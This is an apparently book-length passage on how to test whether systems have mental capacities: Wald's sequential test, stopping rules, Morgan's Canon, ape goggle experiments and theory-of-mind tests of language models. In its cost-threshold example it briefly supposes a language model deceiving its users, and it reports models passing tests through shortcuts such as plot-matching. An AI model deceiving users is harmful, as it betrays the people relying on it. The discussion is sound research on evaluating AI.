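With enough patience, both will almost certainly get the result they want. Suppose that a system without the capacity has a 5% chance of passing any one test, and that the tests are independent. The chance that it passes at least one of 14 tests is

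1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

Now suppose that a capable system passes any one test 98% of the time. The chance that it fails at least one of 50 tests is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

People can mislead without lying by announcing one test result as though it were the only one. An enthusiast might run 14 tests and report only the single pass. If a capable system would pass each test 90% of the time, one pass and 13 failures are nearly 300 billion times more probable for a system that lacks the capacity than for one that has it. A stopping rule guards against this kind of selection by specifying when to stop testing and whether to accept, reject or suspend the attribution at that point.

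### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, described a plan for collecting cases until the total evidence is strong enough to decide. For a mental capacity, it works like this:

1. State two hypotheses that each give a probability for every result. For example, a system with the capacity passes 90% of the time, and one that relies on a shortcut passes 10% of the time.
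2. Choose two acceptable error rates: α for accepting a system that lacks the capacity, and β for rejecting a system that has it.
3. Start with a total of 1. After each test, multiply the total by the likelihood ratio of the result.
4. Accept the attribution if the total reaches an upper threshold, reject it if the total falls to a lower one, and otherwise run another test.

*Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) gives the usual thresholds:

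upper threshold = (1 − β) ÷ α

lower threshold = β ÷ (1 − α)

With both error rates at 5%, the thresholds are 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 and 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 1/19. Because the upper threshold is 19, every run of results that ends in acceptance is at least 19 times as probable if the system has the capacity as if it lacks it, and so is acceptance overall. If the investigator accepts 95% of capable systems, they will therefore accept at most 95% ÷ 19 = 5% of the others. These thresholds are approximate, and one of the actual error rates can slightly exceed 5%. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, use the stricter thresholds of 20 and 0.05, which keep both rates at or below 5%.

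The table applies the thresholds of 19 and 1/19 to three tests.

| Pass rate with the capacity | Pass rate with the shortcut | Ratio of a pass | Ratio of a failure | Passes in a row to accept | Failures in a row to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.11 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 0.5 | 25 | 5 |
| 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.56 | 2 | 6 |

On the test in the middle row, even a capable system would pass 25 times in a row only about 7% of the time. It would usually fail some items, and each failure would offset the evidence from about six passes. The investigator would therefore need roughly 70 items on average, compared with two or three on the test in the top row.

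Continuing to test doesn't help the enthusiast, provided that every result is counted. On the test in the top row, passes have to outnumber failures by two. A system that relies on the shortcut would have only a 1 in 81 chance of reaching that lead, even if testing never stopped.

Wald's test also saves work. Ramdas and Wang compared it with fixing the number of tosses beforehand, using each method to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time. With both error rates at 5%, the fixed method needed 280 tosses, while Wald's test needed about 140 on average.

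The probability of an attribution depends on the starting probability as well as the total, so a total of 19 doesn't by itself make the attribution 95% probable. An investigator who starts at 0.2 has odds of 0.25, and a total of 19 raises them to 4.75, a probability of about 0.83. For the same investigator, two passes on the test in the top row give a total of 81 and a probability of about 0.95.

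The test can also mislead if neither hypothesis is right. When Ramdas and Wang simulated a coin that landed heads 55% of the time, Wald's test gave each verdict about half the time. A language model could also fit neither hypothesis if it used a sound method on some stories and a shortcut on others. Suppose it passed half the items on the test in the top row. The investigator would reach a verdict after four items on average, but the verdict would be as arbitrary as a coin toss. They would do better to give the model more items and find out which kinds of story it gets wrong.

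### Why near-copies don't count as separate tests

Multiplying the ratios is legitimate only if the results are independent, given that the system has the capacity and also given that it lacks it. If they aren't, the ratio for a second pass has to take the first into account:

P(second pass, given the capacity and the first pass) ÷ P(second pass, given the shortcut and the first pass)

Suppose systems without the capacity pass a version of Sally's story 10% of the time. If each of them gets about one version in ten right by luck, passing another version would multiply the total by 9 again. But if one in ten of them has memorised the plot and gets every version right, while the others always fail, a system that had passed one version would pass the next whether or not it had the capacity. In that case, a hundred retellings with new names could not raise the total above 9.

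The same goes for failures. If a model miscounts the letters in 50 words because of how its input is split into tokens, those 50 failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to 50.

Tests that look different may share a weakness. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model without the capacity has an unknown shortcut that works on every story in a large collection. Even if the model passes every story, the combined likelihood ratio in favour of the capacity can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, which is less than the 19 needed to raise the investigator's confidence from 50% to 95%. To get further, the investigator needs another kind of evidence, such as the effect of swapping activations between stories.

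### Whether the stopping rule affects the evidence

Statisticians disagree about whether the reason an investigator stopped collecting data affects how strongly the results count as evidence. *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (Fletcher, 2023) describes two researchers who catch fruit flies one at a time and record their eye colour. Each ends up with nine white-eyed flies and three red-eyed ones, but one had planned to observe 12 flies and the other had planned to stop at the third red-eyed fly.

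Both researchers test the hypothesis that the two colours are equally common by calculating a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as theirs if the hypothesis is true. The p-value is about 0.07 for the researcher who planned on 12 flies and about 0.03 for the one who waited for the third red-eyed fly, because the two plans could have produced different sets of results. By the usual standard of 0.05, only the second researcher can reject the hypothesis.

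The same thing would happen with a language model that got nine out of 12 two-choice questions right. But the likelihood ratio would not depend on the plan. If we compare the hypothesis that the model gets 75% of such questions right with the hypothesis that it guesses, the ratio is about 4.8 either way.

Likelihoodists hold that the likelihood ratios contain all the evidence in the data, so the plan for when to stop collecting data is irrelevant once the results are in. Most Bayesians agree. In 1963 Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote that researchers don't need a plan, and can stop because the telephone rings or the money runs out.

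Error statisticians hold that a result is good evidence only if the method behind it would rarely have misled us. The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends this view in *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025). A researcher who collects data until the p-value, calculated as if the sample size had been fixed, falls below 0.05 will eventually reject the hypothesis being tested even if it is true. Critics object that, on this view, the evidence depends on what the researcher might have done if the results had been disappointing. Mayo replies that only the procedure the researcher followed matters. Someone who planned 100 observations and got a p-value of 0.02 can report 0.02, even if they might have been tempted to continue after a worse result.

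The disagreement matters less when both hypotheses make definite predictions. In *StatSci and PhilSci*, Mayo (2012) accepts that the high risk of error disappears if the researcher compares two specific values chosen beforehand, but considers this irrelevant to the original problem, where the alternative is any value other than the one being tested.

Fletcher argues that unreliability can remain even when the hypotheses are two specific values. Suppose a researcher examines flies until the data favour, however slightly, the hypothesis that 60% have white eyes over the hypothesis that 50% do, or until seven flies have been examined. If the true figure is 50%, the data will end up favouring 60% about 73% of the time. A likelihoodist can answer that the likelihood ratio is never more than 1.2 when the researcher stops, so the misleading evidence is common but extremely weak. This is a good answer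 only if the researcher reports the size of the ratio and not just which hypothesis came out ahead.

An investigator who tests whether a language model tracks beliefs or uses a specified shortcut can use Wald's thresholds without worrying much about this dispute. One who asks only whether the model does better than chance has to allow for how many times they looked at the results. Backe argues that likelihoodists can also care about the stopping rule when they plan an experiment, because some plans are much less reliable than others. On either view, leaving out unwelcome results misrepresents the evidence.

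### Morgan's Canon

Wald's test requires a pass rate for each hypothesis, which researchers often can't supply. Psychologists who study animals have long used a rule that doesn't require one. In 1894 Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote that we must not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. His contemporaries saw a dog open a latched gate with its nose and concluded that it understood latches, when it might have learned the trick by trial and error. By the same rule, we should not credit a language model with tracking Sally's belief if a memorised plot would explain its answer.

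Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan’s Canon*, distinguishes four versions of the rule:

- The prohibitive version forbids any explanation of animal behaviour in terms of mental states.
- The conservative version tells researchers to adopt the lower explanation whenever it fits the data.
- The restraining version tells them not to accept the higher explanation while a lower one is available, but allows them to suspend judgement.
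- The cautionary version only reminds them how easily people have been fooled. Clever Hans, for example, was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around it.

Fitzpatrick rejects all four, including the conservative version, which makes the lower explanation the default. If the data fit both explanations equally well, they give no reason to adopt the lower one, and researchers can stay neutral. The philosopher Elliott Sober and others add that it is also a mistake to deny an animal a capacity it has. A rule that guards only against attributing too much makes this mistake more likely. Sober argued instead that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism", as Millière and Rathkopf note.

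Defenders of Morgan's canon often say that lower explanations are simpler. Fitzpatrick answers that different kinds of simplicity can favour different explanations. Morgan himself thought it would often be simpler to explain an animal's behaviour the way we explain our own. Sober pointed out that if people and chimpanzees behave alike, one capacity inherited from a common ancestor may require fewer evolutionary changes than two separate mechanisms.

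Fitzpatrick also observes that a lower explanation may require more assumptions about what an animal has already experienced. This applies to language models too, although Sober's point does not, because they share no ancestor with us. If a model succeeds on a hundred very different stories, explaining its success by shortcuts may require many shortcuts and suitable training text for each, whereas explaining it by belief-tracking might require only one mechanism.

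A better defence is that simple processes are more common in nature, so they are more probable before we look at the data. Fitzpatrick accepts this where there is evidence for it. For instance, a fruit fly's brain is probably too small for the fly to think about its own thoughts. Similarly, memorisation is a likely explanation when a model succeeds on Sally's story, but an unlikely one when the story has a new plot written last week. These judgements depend on evidence about each case, so they don't justify a general preference for lower explanations.

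According to Clatterbuck and Sober, Morgan argued differently. He assumed that any organism with a higher faculty also has a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already produces some behaviour, that behaviour gives no reason to think the higher one evolved. Training resembles natural selection in this respect, but a shortcut for Sally's story would not help a model predict the dialogue in a novel, and tracking beliefs might. So even if a shortcut is enough to pass the test, the capacity may still have brought an advantage in training.

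*Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealisation* suggests using simple explanations to generate hypotheses rather than to choose between them. An experimenter can list the shortcuts a model might use, then design a story on which each shortcut would give the wrong answer.

*Evidence in Default* (2023) argues against treating any model of an animal's mind as the default. The objection also applies to defaults that favour attributing mental capacities, such as the one Grzankowski and colleagues propose. Gilestro thinks the evidence about current language models has shifted the default, so we should now ask which failures would justify attributing less to them. But a default is unnecessary when the evidence supports an attribution, and it can't make up for missing evidence.

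### A criterion fixed in advance

Gilestro also proposes a rule that doesn't rely on a default. Imagine that language models keep improving until they match or exceed human experts at new tasks, theory of mind and mathematical reasoning. Gilestro asks sceptics at what point they would concede that this is no longer mimicry. Their criterion has to be:

- operational, which means that someone could run the test and measure the outcome. "Genuine understanding" doesn't qualify.
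- consistent, which means that meeting it would also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.
- fixed in advance, with a commitment to change the verdict if a system meets it.

A sceptic might require a model to get at least 95 out of 100 stories right before crediting it with theory of mind. The stories would all be written after the model's training ended, with plots that differ from those of any published test. This standard can be measured, and the sceptic could also credit a child with theory of mind for the same result.

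A consistent standard can give the same result different weight for different test-takers. A high score on a published bar exam is weaker evidence about a language model than about a law graduate, since the model may have memorised more of the answers. A sceptic can reasonably insist on unpublished questions, because a graduate who passed those would also get credit. But it would be inconsistent to hold the model to a standard that capable people would fail, such as never making a silly mistake.

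Requiring sceptics to change their verdict whenever a system meets their criterion is too strict. Anyone who had named world-class chess as the criterion for general intelligence would have had to attribute general intelligence to Deep Blue, which met the criterion without having the capacity. It would be fairer to let sceptics withdraw a criterion if they can demonstrate a flaw in it, for example by building such a program, and to expect them to change their verdict if they can't.

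Enthusiasts should fix a criterion in advance too, including which obstacles they would accept as excuses for a failure.

### Thresholds set by the cost of error

Wald left investigators to choose how much risk of each kind of error to tolerate. If accepting a system that lacks the capacity would be especially harmful, they might set α at 1% and β at 10%. The upper threshold would then rise from 19 to 90, and the lower one from 0.05 to about 0.10.

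Costs can also determine how probable a capacity must be before we act as if it were present. Let p be the probability that a system has the capacity, a the cost of wrongly acting as if it does, and d the cost of wrongly acting as if it doesn't. The expected costs of the two policies are (1 − p) × a and p × d. Acting as if the capacity is present is therefore cheaper when

p > a ÷ (a + d)

Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that a model can track people's beliefs. A safety team is deciding whether to guard against the model deceiving its users. If missing a real danger would be 19 times as bad as taking unnecessary precautions, the team should take precautions when the probability is above 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05. A company is deciding whether to let the same model advise families about their quarrels. If relying on an ability the model lacks would be 19 times as bad as failing to use one it has, the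 company should go ahead only if the probability is above 0.95. At 0.3, the team should therefore take precautions and the company should not let the model advise families.

The team should therefore act as if the model can track beliefs, and the company should act as if it can't. Both decisions are reasonable on the same evidence. If crossing such a threshold showed that the model had the capacity, and falling short showed that it didn't, the model would both have and lack the capacity. The decisions are cases of acceptance rather than belief, like the defence lawyer's decision to treat a client as innocent.

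People sometimes mistake a decision for a finding when they hear it without the reasons for it. "The safety team treats the model as able to deceive" can easily become "experts found that the model understands people". Ramdas and Wang separate measures of evidence from the decisions that people base on them. If an investigator reports the total likelihood ratio as well as the decision, people with different costs and starting probabilities can decide for themselves.

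### "But does it really understand?"

Even after a model has met a criterion, someone can ask whether it really has the capacity. The question is useful when the person is asking for a further observation. The table gives some examples for a model that answers "basket".

| Does the model really track Sally's belief, or does it… | What would help to answer the question |
|---|---|
| recognise a famous plot? | Its answers to stories with new plots |
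| hold a record of her belief that it never uses? | Whether its answer changes when researchers swap the activations that carry the record |
| detect outdated information of any kind? | Whether swapping the same activations also affects its answers about outdated photographs |
| do everything that tracking her belief involves, but without really tracking it? | Nothing, unless the questioner names a further difference |

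The question in the bottom row can follow any result, so answering it with more tests leads to a regress. Gilestro argues that calling something mimicry implies that it lacks some property the real thing has. If nobody can say what that property is or what difference it makes, "the model mimics understanding" means no more than "the model does what something that understands does". Gilestro compares such a property to vital force, which people once invoked to explain life.

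To end the regress, we can ask the questioner what they would expect to observe only if the capacity were real. If they name a behaviour or an internal mechanism, we can test for it. Their question may also be about the system's history. A copy of a Vermeer could match the original in every brushstroke and still not be a Vermeer, and records of who painted it could settle the matter. Similarly, more performance tests would not help someone whose question is about how a model was trained.

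A critic who says that a model doesn't really understand might mean that it isn't conscious. Gilestro asks critics to explain why the missing property belongs to intelligence rather than to consciousness, agency or having a body. The critic may have an answer, since some philosophers think that understanding requires consciousness. But the critic then has to defend that view, and more false-belief tests would be irrelevant to it.

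If the questioner can't name any difference that the supposed property would make, there is nothing left to test. This doesn't prove that the property is unreal, since it could exist without leaving a trace we can detect. But it is a good reason to stop testing and describe what the model does and how it does it. People can agree on that description and still disagree about whether to call it understanding.

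### When to suspend judgement

Wald's test ends in acceptance or rejection, but an investigator may run out of useful tests while the total evidence is still between the thresholds. It is then right to stop and suspend judgement. The same applies when the available tests have likelihood ratios close to 1, as with a model's reports of pain, where a thousand more reports would hardly help. It also applies when a model's results fit neither hypothesis, at least until someone proposes a better one.

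Gilestro distinguishes disciplined from undisciplined agnosticism. Disciplined agnostics name the question they are undecided about and say what would change their minds. For instance, they might accept that a model solves new problems flexibly but suspend judgement about whether its words are connected to the world. Undisciplined agnostics never say what evidence would be enough, so they can go on calling themselves undecided whatever researchers find.

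An investigator can suspend judgement about a capacity without treating it as absent or giving it a probability of exactly one half. Someone who puts the probability at 0.3 can decline to say whether a model tracks beliefs and still take easy precautions in case it does. Suspension can also be temporary. If the total stays at 10 because one unknown shortcut might work on every story in a collection, running more stories of the same kind won't help. The investigator should resume testing when someone devises a test on which that shortcut would fail.

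## Tests of theory of mind in apes and language models

Long before language models existed, psychologists were trying to design tests that could not be passed by shortcuts. Some wanted to know whether chimpanzees understand what others can see. A low-ranking chimpanzee tends to avoid food that a dominant rival can see. It may work out that the rival sees the food and will therefore take it, or it may only have learned that rivals take food that is in front of their open eyes, without understanding that they see it. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and colleagues argued that the usual experiments could never distinguish between these explanations. Philosophers, including Robert Lurz, call this the logical problem.

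### The logical problem

Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, sets out the two explanations as chains. Let s be an observable situation, such as a rival facing food with nothing in the way. Let c be the mental state it produces (seeing the food) and b the resulting behaviour (taking it).

- Mind-reading: s → c → b
- Behaviour-reading: s → b

An animal that knows that an observable situation s leads to a mental state c, and that c leads to a behaviour b, has the information to connect s with b directly. So a behaviour-reading animal with the right rule would do whatever a mind-reading animal does in an experiment. Lurz, quoted in *Three Responses to the Logical Problem*, writes that every mind-reading hypothesis has a "complementary behavior-reading hypothesis" that relies on the same cues. If a pass is equally probable on both hypotheses, its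 likelihood ratio is 1 and it supports neither over the other.

Halina replies that the same is true of people, who also have to work out what others see from cues such as eyes, heads and walls. A rule that goes straight from those cues to behaviour could always replace this reasoning. No single experiment can exclude such a rule, but a varied set of experiments can make it implausible. Chimpanzees treat a person as unable to see something when the person faces away, closes their eyes or sits behind an opaque barrier. These situations look quite different, but in all of them the person can't see. A chimpanzee that relied only on behavioural rules would need one for each situation, and sceptics have tended to propose the rules only after the results were in.

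This reply works only if the situations share no observable cue. Lurz suggested that they do share one, an unobstructed line between the eyes and the object. A chimpanzee might check for such a line without understanding that anyone sees the object.

Failures can also mislead. In 1996 Povinelli and Timothy Eddy reported that chimpanzees begging for food took little notice of whether a person could see them. But the chimpanzees had to choose between two people, which is an unusual situation for them, and they needed hundreds of trials to learn to do it. When later researchers presented one person at a time, chimpanzees were more sensitive to whether the person could see.

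### The goggles test

In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a way round the logical problem, and Povinelli and Vonk later refined it. Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, describe the imagined procedure. With colours added for illustration, it goes like this:

1. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles. From outside they differ only in the colour of the rim. From inside, the red pair is transparent and the blue pair is opaque.
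2. The chimpanzee never sees anyone else use the goggles.
3. Two experimenters each put on one pair.
4. The chimpanzee can beg for food from either of them.

A mind reader should beg from the person in the red goggles, because it could see through them when it wore them. A behaviour reader should have no preference, because it has never seen people behave differently in red and blue rims and so could not have learned a rule about them. The two hypotheses therefore predict different results in this test, which they did not in the earlier experiments.

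Children pass a version of the test at 18 months. Meltzoff and Brooks gave some infants an opaque blindfold and others a trick blindfold that looked opaque but let the wearer see through it. An adult then put the blindfold on and turned towards an object. Infants who had worn the trick blindfold followed the adult's gaze more often.

### What the apes did

Karg and colleagues first tried something similar with 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda, using masks on handles instead of blindfolds. The chimpanzees looked where the masked experimenter seemed to be looking on about 60% of trials in both conditions, so what they had experienced made no difference. Karg and colleagues suspected that chimpanzees follow a turned head automatically because a glance takes almost no effort.

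In their next experiment, the chimpanzee lost a piece of banana if it chose the wrong box. It could steal from either of two boxes while a human competitor sat opposite, ready to pull the food away if she saw a hand reaching for it. One box had an opaque lid and the other had a lid made of fly screen. The chimpanzee had seen through the screen while the lid was open. Once both lids were closed, they looked equally opaque from the chimpanzee's side, but the competitor could still see through the screen.

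The 18 chimpanzees chose the opaque box about 56% of the time, a small but statistically significant preference. Only six of them chose it more than half the time both in this condition and in an easier one, where the second lid was transparent from both sides. As a group they did no better in the easier condition, so something other than the difficulty of working out the competitor's view may have limited their performance. When the competitor left the room, they had no clear preference between an opaque and a transparent box. They also didn't improve over the trials, as they should have if they were learning which lid led to a reward.

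Those experiments concerned seeing. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues had already tested belief in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016). They showed apes films in which someone moved or removed an object while an actor was away. As the actor came back to look for it, the apes looked towards the place where he wrongly believed it to be. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) reached a similar conclusion from what apes did to help a person. In both studies, however, the apes might have been using a simple rule, such as "people search where they last saw the thing".

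In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, combined the film with the goggles test. They worked with 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans:

1. Each ape met a white cloth barrier. For 24 apes it was see-through at close range, and for 23 it was opaque. From a distance the two barriers looked the same.
2. All the apes watched the same film. An actor sees a character in an ape suit hide an object in one of two boxes, then goes behind the barrier.
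3. The character moves the object to the other box, then takes it away altogether.
4. The actor comes back and reaches between the boxes for six seconds, while a camera tracks the ape's eyes.

An ape that thinks the actor saw nothing should expect him to search the first box. Kano and colleagues calculated a score for each ape:

score = (time looking at the first box − time looking at the other box) ÷ total time looking at either

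Apes that had learned the barrier was opaque scored higher than apes that had seen through it (p = 0.033). The former looked longer at the first box than chance would predict, and the latter had no clear preference. Every ape watched the same film, so the rule that people look for things where they last saw them can explain the difference only if the apes also took into account what the actor could see from behind the barrier.

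The evidence is still thin. Seventeen of the 47 apes looked at neither box during those six seconds, which left 13 in one group and 17 in the other. Kano and colleagues also recorded which box each ape looked at first, and found no difference between the groups. Using two measures also made it more likely that one would produce a significant result by chance. In the result's favour, Kano and colleagues had predicted its direction, and it agrees with the result from the earlier film. However, the measure itself is unreliable. Several attempts to get the same kind of result from human adults and infants have failed, even though human adults have a theory of mind.

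The test is also more informative because animals can fail it. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* found no sign that dogs make the inference.

The first of two remaining objections is a new version of Lurz's. The ape might learn from its own experience only whether the cloth blocks a line of sight, and then apply an old rule about how people behave around things that block lines of sight. This saves the behaviour-reading hypothesis, but by giving the ape an idea that predicts most of what the idea of seeing would. The two ideas lead to different predictions when someone can see a thing without a direct line to it, as in a mirror. Kano and colleagues cite, as evidence against the objection, a later study in which Lurz and others watched chimpanzees gesture to people in mirrors.

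The other objection comes from Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill, who argue that people have a quick, limited system for tracking minds and a slower, more flexible one. The limited system records where someone last encountered an object, which is enough to pass every experiment described so far. This system should fail when the person sees the object but mistakes it for something else. Kano and colleagues say nobody has yet settled whether apes can handle such cases.

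### The first tests on language models

Language models have had far more opportunity than apes to learn rules about seeing and believing, because people often write about both. The early studies of models repeated much of the debate about apes within about two years.

In 2023 Michal Kosinski gave GPT-3 standard false-belief stories, and it did about as well as nine-year-old children, according to Millière and Buckner. Its training data almost certainly included such stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fuller version of the study from 2024, for which a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks. Each task also had versions in which the character's belief was true, and a model got credit for the task only if it answered every version correctly. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

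Because the wording was new, models could not pass by reciting a stored answer, and the true-belief versions kept them from passing by always naming the original container. A model could still have learned the general structure of these stories, including the phrases that usually show whether a character has missed something.

James Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared three models with 1,907 people on a range of tests. GPT-4 did about as well as people on false beliefs and better on irony. It did worse on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she should get new ones. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that it couldn't tell from the story. LLaMA2-70B, which was weaker on most of the other tests, did better than people on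 faux pas.

GPT-4's failure and LLaMA2's success on the faux pas test were both misleading. When Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 gave the right answer. It had been able to make the inference but had avoided committing to an answer. LLaMA2 had probably used a shortcut. In every standard faux pas story the speaker doesn't know, so a model that always attributes ignorance gets full marks. When Strachan and colleagues wrote versions in which the speaker probably did know, LLaMA2's advantage disappeared. The follow-up didn't establish how GPT-4 had answered the false-belief stories, most of which kept the familiar structure.

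### One altered story in full

Tomer Ullman tested for that kind of shortcut in 2023, soon after Kosinski's first results. In rough outline, one of the standard stories has Sam find a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see what is inside, but reads the label. The question is what Sam believes is in the bag.

The right answer is chocolate. Ullman then made the bag transparent but kept the "chocolate" label and left the rest of the story almost the same. Sam can now see the popcorn, so the right answer is popcorn.

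| How the model answers | Opaque bag | Transparent bag |
|---|---|---|
| Works out what Sam can see and so believes | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| Matches the story to the familiar plot | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Reports what is really in the bag | Popcorn | Popcorn |
| What GPT-3.5 answered | Chocolate | Chocolate |

A model could pass the opaque-bag story by matching the plot, or the transparent-bag story by reporting the facts, without tracking beliefs. Only the answers to both stories together can separate belief-tracking from these two alternatives. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that GPT-3.5 passed many original stories but did not account for the changed belief in the altered ones.

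GPT-3.5's answers fit plot-matching, but also a model that tracks beliefs and lacks the information that people can see through transparent plastic. An experimenter could check by asking the model whether Sam can see what is in the bag. If it answers "yes" and still says Sam believes the bag contains chocolate, it has the relevant fact but isn't using it to work out what Sam believes.

Newer models that reason in writing before they answer do much better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* found that such models failed completely on only two kinds of altered story. In one example, someone moves a flower while a character, Adu, is away. Claude's summary of its reasoning began by wrongly calling the story "a classic false belief task", and Claude gave the answer that would be right for such a task.

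This looks like plot-matching, but the paper suggests that the models may instead be bad at picturing the scene, which a reader has to do to notice that the alteration matters. Adding a sentence that states what Adu can see can separate the two explanations. If the model then answers correctly, its trouble was in picturing the scene, but if it still treats the story as the classic one, it was matching the plot.

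Sclar and colleagues searched for failures automatically, using a program that generates stories by varying who enters, leaves, talks and moves things. Sahin and colleagues report that on the stories the program found hardest for the models, GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0%. The program kept stories because models failed on them, so these scores don't show how often the models fail in general. An enthusiast's report of a single pass is similarly poor evidence of how often a model succeeds. Adults sometimes fail on altered stories too, and a fair comparison would need stories selected to be hard for people. Both models date from 2024, and far more capable ones have since replaced them.

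### How far the statistics of language go

A sceptic may say that models pass false-belief tests because of patterns in language, without any grasp of belief. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* measured how much such patterns could explain, using 41 models whose parameters are public. In a typical passage, John puts a book in a box and someone else moves it to a basket, either in front of John or while he is away. The passage ends with "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to "box" and "basket". Each of the 12 scenarios had 16 versions, which varied what the character saw, the final sentence and the order in which the passage mentioned the two places. In an earlier study, 613 people had each completed one of the same passages.

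| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Average of the 41 models | 56.4% |
| Best models | 74.5% |
| People | 82.7% |

Fourteen of the 41 models gave probabilities that depended reliably on whether John had seen the move. Even the best models didn't fully account for people's answers, because what John had seen still helped to predict those answers after the researchers controlled for a model's probabilities.

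A smaller effect had the opposite result. People were more likely to name the place where the book used to be after "John thinks" than after "John looks for", whatever John had seen. The models showed the same tendency, and the size of the effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for models. This is probably because writers often use "thinks" when the thought is false, a pattern people could have picked up from language alone. The effect matters for writing test items, since changing a verb can alter the answers even when the character's view stays the same.

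Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. If that continued, a model ten times the size of the best ones, which had 13 billion parameters, would score about as well as people. The gap between 74.5% and 82.7% therefore doesn't establish that a reader can't learn from text to follow beliefs as well as people do. The trend is rough, though, since the largest models in the study weren't the best, and the study didn't include the leading commercial models.

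If a large model trained only on text did as well as people, this would show that the skill can be learned from text alone. It wouldn't show that the model relies on word associations, since a network can learn a general method from examples, as small networks did with modular addition.

### Predicting and influencing what people do

Apes can't answer questions, so psychologists have tested their theory of mind by observing where they beg, steal or look. Tests of language models have mostly relied on questions, but a model may be able to say what someone believes without using that information for anything else.

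In 2024 Yuling Gu and colleagues tested language models' theory of mind with short everyday stories. In one, Mary takes a can of crisps to the supermarket till, not knowing that the crisps are mouldy. Most models correctly answered that Mary didn't know about the mould. They were much worse at predicting that she would pay for the crisps, although this follows from that answer. The result suggests that success on direct questions about knowledge can overstate a model's ability to use the answers. It might also reflect a tendency to predict what Mary ought to do, which is to complain.

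Matthew Riemer and colleagues (2025) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. They argue that most benchmarks test only the literal kind. They found that leading open models could do well at prediction and still respond badly to partners who followed very simple strategies.

But a model may fail to act well because it is bad at planning, rather than because it misunderstands minds. In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues described a persuasion game that addresses this problem. The player has to get someone to choose a particular proposal by telling them facts about it, and it helps to ask first what that person already knows and wants. People did about 11% better than OpenAI's o1-preview. In a version that gave the player this information at the start, o1-preview did better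 than people. Both versions required similar planning, so the model probably had difficulty finding out what the other person knew and wanted.

Language models are worth comparing with simple programs as well as with people. In the game Decrypto, players have to give clues that a teammate will understand and an opponent won't. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which language models did worse at this than people, and worse than simple programs that compare words by how similarly people use them. Because those programs have no theory of mind, the models' low scores are only weak evidence that they lack one, and a moderately good score would be only weak evidence that they have one.

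Some newer tests require more than conversation. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) assesses whether models can cause someone else to believe something through planning and action. *EnactToM* (2026) tests functional theory of mind in agents that act in an environment. Models are less able to pass such tests by plot-matching, because the right move depends on the state of the environment and there is no familiar last sentence to complete. More can also go wrong in these tests, so they need a control like the one in Moore's game.

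These results come from older models, and developers have since released more capable ones, such as OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024. The results are a better guide to which tests are worth running than to what the strongest models can do now.

### Beliefs, photographs and variables

Passing an altered story still doesn't settle whether a model represents beliefs or only notices that some record is out of date. Sahin and colleagues tested this directly, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. They used matched tasks of three kinds:

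- Belief: Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
- Photograph: someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue before Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show it?
- Code: a program copies a list and then changes the original. What does the copy contain?

In a second version of each task, the record is up to date. Alice sees Bob move the truck, the photographer arrives after the move, or the program gives the list a second name instead of copying it.

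The researchers swapped the outputs of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, between versions of a task. They did this one head at a time and recorded how the model's answer changed. One group of heads, in the middle-to-late layers, responded to whether the record was out of date. A mostly separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. Largely the same heads mattered for beliefs, photographs and code.

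They then took the average difference that an outdated photograph made to the first group of heads, and added it while the model read about Alice. This shifted the model's answer about her belief slightly more than the difference from belief stories did. The difference from code had 75% of the effect. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The difference from belief stories had 68% of the full effect on photographs and 36% on code, so the three tasks don't share everything.

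People seem to differ from the model. The right temporoparietal junction, a brain region near the right ear, responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, though researchers dispute how specialised it is. The model may still track what Alice believes, because something has to establish that she didn't see the truck move before any general mechanism can treat her belief as out of date. Sahin and colleagues describe a signal that Prakash and colleagues found inside a model. The signal depends on whether one character can observe another's actions, and it controls whether the model includes a change in the first character's belief. A model may combine a special step for working out who saw what with a general mechanism for handling the result.

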